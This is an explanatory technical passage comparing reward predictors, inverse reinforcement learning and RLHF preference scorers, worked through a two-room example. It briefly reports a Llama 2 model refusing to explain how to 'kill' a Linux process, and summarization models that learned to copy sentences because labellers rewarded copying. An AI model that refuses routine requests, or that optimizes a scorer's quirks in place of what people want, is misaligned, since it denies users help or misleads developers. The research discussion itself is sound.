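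### Experts who do not always choose the best action

Real demonstrations contain detours and inconsistent choices, and a strict test of optimality may leave only constant rewards. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart and colleagues, 2008) treats the expert as likely, but not certain, to choose well. In an environment without randomness, the probability of a trajectory ζ is

$$P(\zeta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{s \in \zeta} R(s)\Big)$$

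Trajectories with equal total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.72 times as likely. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the expert's average features, so it adds the fewest assumptions beyond that match.

If an expert starts in A and makes two choices, it can visit the rooms in the order AAA, AAB, ABA or ABB. With the true reward, the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the probabilities are about 7, 20, 20 and 53 per cent. To recover an unknown reward, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. At that point, the model's expected features equal the expert's. If the expert ends up in B after 80 per cent of its choices, instead of the 73 per cent expected under the true reward, the algorithm raises the difference in reward between B and A from 1 to ln 4, or about 1.39. The algorithm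 can therefore use frequencies to estimate how much better B is, whereas the optimality condition shows only that B is at least as good as A.

Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to GPS records from drivers on a road network with hundreds of thousands of states. Their model used about 20 features to recommend routes and to predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. Where outcomes are random, the simple formula can treat a lucky outcome as if the expert had chosen it. A later version, maximum causal entropy, accounts for what the expert could know when it acted. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation at the time.

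Economists derived closely related formulas in a different way. In their models of choice over time, people always choose what is best for them, but the researcher cannot see everything that affects the choice. For example, an expert who stays in A may have met a friend there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption about these hidden influences, both approaches give the same choice probabilities. The researcher therefore cannot tell from the data alone whether the expert made a mistake or had a reason the researcher could not see.

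### Reward shaping

Even unlimited data leave another ambiguity if the reward can depend on more than the current state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) that the best policies stay the same after adding a term of the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Developers use such terms to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice known as reward shaping. Along a trajectory, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the discounted $-\Phi(s)$ of the next step. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. The theorem also says that no other kind of added term is safe in every environment.

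For the two rooms, let Φ be the optimal value, 9 for A and 10 for B:

| Room | Action | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | move | 0 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |
| A | stay | 0 | 0 + 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 |
| B | stay | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| B | move | 1 | 1 + 8.1 − 10 = −0.9 |

The shaped reward is 0 for what the expert does and −0.9 for anything else, so it no longer shows that B is the better room. Shaping also leaves the choice probabilities under maximum causal entropy unchanged, so an observer cannot use the expert's occasional mistakes to tell which column is the real one. The observer can rule out the shaped column by assuming that the reward depends only on the room, but this assumption about the expert does not come from the data.

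Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found in 2021 that, for these partly random experts, demonstrations under two different discount factors can remove the ambiguity if the reward is the same in both. The shaping term contains the discount factor, so a shaped reward that fits one set of demonstrations generally doesn't fit the other. Demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can also remove the ambiguity.

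### Why recover a reward at all

Ng and Russell argue that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A developer who only needs to match the expert could train a network to copy the expert's actions, but a recovered reward is more useful when the environment changes. Suppose someone rewires the two rooms so that "stay" changes rooms and "move" does not. A copied policy still chooses "move" in A, remains there and gets a return of 0. An agent with the recovered reward (−1, 1) can work out a new policy, choose "stay" and get 9.

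The shaped column, stored by room and action, fails just as the copied policy does, because it still rewards "move" in A. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore separate the reward from the shaping. They train a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a step came from the expert or from the learning agent:

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

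Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses that action. The discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's while the agent learns to imitate the expert, until $e^f$ equals the expert's action probabilities. The function h accounts for the shaping, and g is the recovered reward. In the two rooms, a maximum-causal-entropy expert with the true reward chooses B about 71 per cent of the time. Setting f equal to the logarithms of its action probabilities gives g(B) − g(A) = 1, the true difference.

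Fu and colleagues tested the method by moving a wall in a maze and by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Rewards that depended only on the state could train a new policy after these changes, while rewards that could also depend on the action transferred poorly.

Economists rely on the same property when they predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been high and varied little, so past data could not show what a tax cut would do. Researchers estimated consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars, then simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

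The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which reflected how travellers weighed traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes based on this reward function scored 16 to 24 per cent higher on a global measure of route quality.

### Wrong assumptions about the expert

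All these methods need a model of how the expert turns a reward into behaviour, and an error in that model can distort or reverse the inferred reward. Suppose an expert prefers B but stays in A because it does not know about the door. If the observer assumes the expert knows every option, the optimality condition becomes R(A) ≥ R(B), the opposite of the truth. More demonstrations from the same expert would make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

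A wrong discount factor can cause similar errors. Suppose crossing the corridor between the rooms takes five steps without reward, and the true rewards are 0.1 in A and 1 in B. Leaving A is better only if its reward is below γ⁵, where γ is the discount factor. An expert with a discount factor of 0.5 stays, because 0.5⁵ is about 0.03. An observer who knows the rewards of B and the corridor but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that A must give at least 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, almost six times the true figure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even mild errors in the model of the expert, including in its discount factor, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

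The observer has to assume something about how the expert's behaviour relates to its reward, because an agent that minimizes a reward of (1, 0) behaves exactly like one that maximizes (0, 1). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that inferring a reward without such assumptions is impossible in full generality. It classes inverse reinforcement learning as a form of reward modelling in which behaviour is the feedback. Its practical objection to the method is that a person can say in one sentence that they want coffee at 8 every morning, which is much easier than making coffee at 8 for several days while a machine watches.

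## How a human-preference scorer differs

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. Few people could control a simulated robot's joints well enough to make it do a backflip, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. A preference scorer learns from these comparisons. For a language model, a developer shows someone two responses to the same prompt and records which one the person chooses.

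### From choices to scores

Most preference scorers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a score r and assumes that a person prefers item i to item j with probability

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \quad \text{where } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, so the loss for one comparison is

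$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose people compare one step in room A with one step in room B and prefer B 73 per cent of the time. If the scorer scores B 1 point higher than A, the loss is 0.31 when someone chooses B and 1.31 when someone chooses A, for an average of 0.58. A gap of 0 gives an average of 0.69, and a gap of 3 gives 0.86. The average loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

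The preference scorer's loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so (0, 1) and (5, 6) fit equally well. A reward predictor has to match the recorded rewards of 0 and 1, so outputs of 5 and 6 would each be wrong by 5. The gap between preference scores measures how consistently people choose B. If 95 per cent chose B, the gap would be about 2.94, although the environment would still give rewards of 0 and 1. If everyone always chose B, a wider gap would always lower the loss, so no finite gap would be best.

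### From video clips to text

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to train agents in Atari games and robot simulations. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and either chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. A network assigned a reward $\hat r$ to every step, and the Bradley–Terry formula compared the totals for the two clips:

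$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{clip 1}} \hat r - \sum_{\text{clip 2}} \hat r\Big)$$

If room A has a reward of 0 and room B has a reward of 1, a clip that visits A, B and B totals 2, and one that visits A, A and B totals 1. The formula again predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer the clip with more time in B. While people compared clips, the agent trained on the network's rewards and produced new behaviour for them to judge.

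Christiano and colleagues called their network a "reward predictor". Like PlaNet's, it outputs a reward for each step. The standard tasks had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to check the results. With 700 comparisons generated from the true reward, the agent nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. Human comparisons were usually slightly less effective, but they worked better on a task called Ant, where the researchers told people to prefer clips of the robot standing upright.

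Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained on the game's score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The backflip, for which no reward function existed, took 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

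The researchers also trained the same network much like a reward model in the earlier sense, using squared error to fit the true total reward for each clip. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than training on comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

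In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gave the name "reward modeling" to the whole procedure of learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. The procedure separates what the agent should achieve from how it should achieve it. It relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. The paper describes a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the trained agent. For example, an agent trained on correct scores for two rooms might never explore the better one, so its behaviour would suggest that the other room is better.

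Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. People chose the best of four continuations of a text. After training on 5,000 such choices about style, the model produced text that people preferred to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) recount in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that later projects asked people to compare pairs instead, and moved on to summaries, general questions and chat. They also note that work on RLHF rarely mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two are closely related.

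Christiano and colleagues' network assigns a reward to each step, but a scorer for a language model usually gives one score to a complete response. RLHF typically treats that response as a single action with nothing after it, so its reward equals its return.

Lambert draws a similar distinction in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. In traditional reinforcement learning, a reward model was meant to approximate the environment's exact reward. In RLHF, its output reflects how likely people are to choose a piece of text over an alternative, and the model supplies the reward in place of the environment.

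| | Reward predictor | Recovered reward function | Preference scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The reward the environment will give | A reward that would explain an expert's behaviour | Which output people will prefer, and how consistently |
| Training data | Recorded rewards | Expert actions or trajectories | Human choices between outputs |
| Input scored | A state, sometimes with an action | A state, sometimes with an action | A complete response, or the steps of a clip |
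| Is the scale fixed? | Yes, by the recorded rewards | Only with further assumptions | Gaps are fixed if the model of human choice is right; the zero point usually is not |
| What can correct it | The next reward from the environment | More behaviour, especially in other environments | More human judgements |
| Main use | Planning and imagined rollouts | Imitating experts, adapting to new environments and predicting behaviour | Supplying the reward in RLHF |

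### What can show a learned reward to be wrong

An agent that plans with a reward predictor can correct an overestimate for room A by staying there and receiving the actual reward of 0. If a preference scorer wrongly outputs 1.2 for A and 1 for B, an agent trained on it also stays in A, but its reward is the score, so the rewards it receives can't expose the error. Someone has to compare the rooms again to reveal the mistake.

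Human judgements are a less stable standard than recorded rewards. Ziegler and colleagues reported that many of their comparisons had no clear right answer. When choosing among four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 per cent of the time. They agreed with the hired labellers 38 per cent of the time on sentiment and 46 per cent on summaries, where random guessing would give 25 per cent.

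More judgements from the same people may not help if those people make the same mistakes. After training on 60,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues' summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The labellers preferred these summaries even to reference summaries written by people, perhaps because some labellers took copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same group of labellers who had trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned what those labellers choose, which may not be what the developers care about.

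Preferences can also be impossible to express as scores. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert points out that they drift over time, depend on context and can be circular. Suppose 73 per cent of people prefer A to B, 73 per cent prefer B to C, and 73 per cent prefer C to A. To match these figures, a Bradley–Terry scorer would need a score gap of 1 for each pair, but the three gaps around the circle have to add up to 0. The best it can do is give A, B and C the same score and predict 50 per cent for every pair, however many comparisons it learns from.

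Where a true reward exists, researchers can measure how far a learned reward is from it. Yu and colleagues describe measures that first remove differences that don't change the best policy, such as those caused by shaping. These measures are well suited to datasets that contain true rewards, but a dataset of preferred chat responses has none.

### What each kind of data leaves open

Even unlimited data may not identify a single reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) works out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data unchanged.

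Recorded rewards leave the least uncertainty about the reward function. An agent that sees the reward for every step is uncertain only about the rewards for steps it never takes. An agent that sees only the total for each complete episode also cannot detect shaping by a function Φ that is zero in every starting state.

An expert's behaviour leaves more of the reward undetermined. Even if the expert acts partly at random, its choices cannot reveal shaping, or a shift of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keeps the average the same. An expert who always acts optimally reveals even less, because its behaviour fits any reward that makes the same actions optimal.

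Comparisons can reveal shaping if the clips start in different places. With Φ equal to 9 in A and 10 in B, the shaped reward is 0 both for moving out of A and for staying in B. Under the shaped reward, people should therefore be evenly split between those two steps, while under the true reward 73 per cent should prefer staying in B. If people instead compare complete trajectories that all start in A, shaping lowers every total by 9, so the comparisons cannot reveal it. RLHF usually compares complete responses to the same prompt, so its data show which response people prefer but not how much each word contributed.

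Skalse and colleagues prove that enough noisy comparisons between clips of behaviour would determine the reward for every possible step, including its zero point, but their proof allows clips of any length, even empty ones. Comparing a step in B with an empty clip would show whether that step's reward is above zero. Christiano and colleagues used clips of equal length, so adding 5 to the reward for every step would raise both totals equally and leave the predicted choice unchanged. They therefore shifted the learned rewards so that they averaged zero.

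The missing zero point matters if the agent can end the episode. With scores of (0, 1), an agent in B would stay there, but with (−5, −4) it would end the episode as soon as it could to avoid more negative scores. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, but did so because an ending can reveal what the task is.

Inconsistent choices make the reward easier to identify. If 73 per cent of people prefer B to A, the percentage shows how large the gap in reward is. If everyone always chose the option with the higher reward, comparisons of single rooms would show only their order. They could show that B is better than C and C is better than A, but not whether C is better than an even gamble between A and B. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data are still enough to find the best policy in the same environment, but perfectly consistent comparisons are an exception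 when outcomes are random.

These results also depend on the model of human error being right. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, in which case a 73 per cent preference for B implies a gap of about 1.13 instead of 1.

### Better predictions, worse policies

A more accurate reward predictor doesn't always make a better agent, as Babaeizadeh and colleagues observed in world models. In the two-room example, the true reward is 0 in A and 1 in B. A predictor that outputs −2 for A and 3 for B has a total squared error of 8, yet it sends the agent to B. A predictor that outputs 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B has a total squared error of only about 0.6, but it keeps the agent in A.

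*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) described this problem for models that predict the next state. Developers train such a model to predict accurately but use it to collect reward, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The researchers took a model that earned a reward of 176 when used to balance a pole on a cart, then searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. The altered model predicted slightly better but earned only 98.

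Giving more weight to data near an expert's trajectory helped when data were scarce, but this requires knowing a good solution in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys other remedies. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), objective mismatch is often acceptable when an agent has a single task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

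*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) extended the idea to RLHF. Developers train the scorer to agree with human choices, train the policy to raise the score, and then evaluate the finished model with other tests. Improvement at one stage may not carry over to the next. Scorers typically match the human choice in at most 60 to 75 per cent of the comparisons that developers hold back for testing, and even a high rate does not rule out a serious error.

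For example, suppose people prefer room B to room A, and room A to room C. Of the test comparisons, 90 per cent are between A and C, 5 per cent between A and B, and 5 per cent between B and C. A scorer that ranks the rooms A, B, C matches people's preferences in 95 per cent of the comparisons, but an agent that follows it goes to A. If the scorer ranked them B, C, A, it would match only 10 per cent, but the agent would go to B, the room people like best.

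Lambert and Calandra cite as a possible symptom a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine way to stop a program. They argue that many remedies for world models will not transfer directly to RLHF, because those remedies can rely on a true reward from the environment. They call for studying the problem and report no new experiments.

### Borderline cases

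Some language-model scorers are closer to the older kind of reward model. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution, for example to a maths problem, ends in the correct answer. Its training data are individual solutions labelled 1 if correct and 0 if not. For a label y and a predicted probability p, the loss is

$$-[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$$

If the model outputs 0.8 for a correct solution, the loss is about 0.22. Like a reward predictor, the model learns from a recorded number on a fixed scale, and an answer key can show that its prediction is wrong. However, it usually makes a prediction after every token (a word or part of a word). Partway through a solution, it is predicting a future result, so its output is closer to a value than to an immediate reward.

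Developers can also train a scorer on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert classes the result as a standard Bradley–Terry model rather than an outcome reward model. Its scores have no fixed zero point, but developers can still use an answer key to find its mistakes, because its labels record which solution is correct rather than which one people prefer.

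Dreamer 4 resembles RLHF in how it uses a learned reward, since both penalize a policy for departing from an earlier one. In Ziegler and colleagues' version, the policy π maximizes

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the prompt, y is the response, r is the score, ρ is the original language model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original policy makes a single choice between A and B and picks each half the time. With scores of 0 and 1 and β = 1, the best new policy picks B 73 per cent of the time. Halving β raises this to 88 per cent. Scores of 5 and 6 give the same results, so the missing zero point does no harm here.

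The penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the scorer is reliable. It also kept the text coherent and on topic in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, where the labellers judged only style. Dreamer 4 uses a penalty for a similar purpose, but its reward head learns from recorded game events, so anyone can check the head's predictions against the recording.
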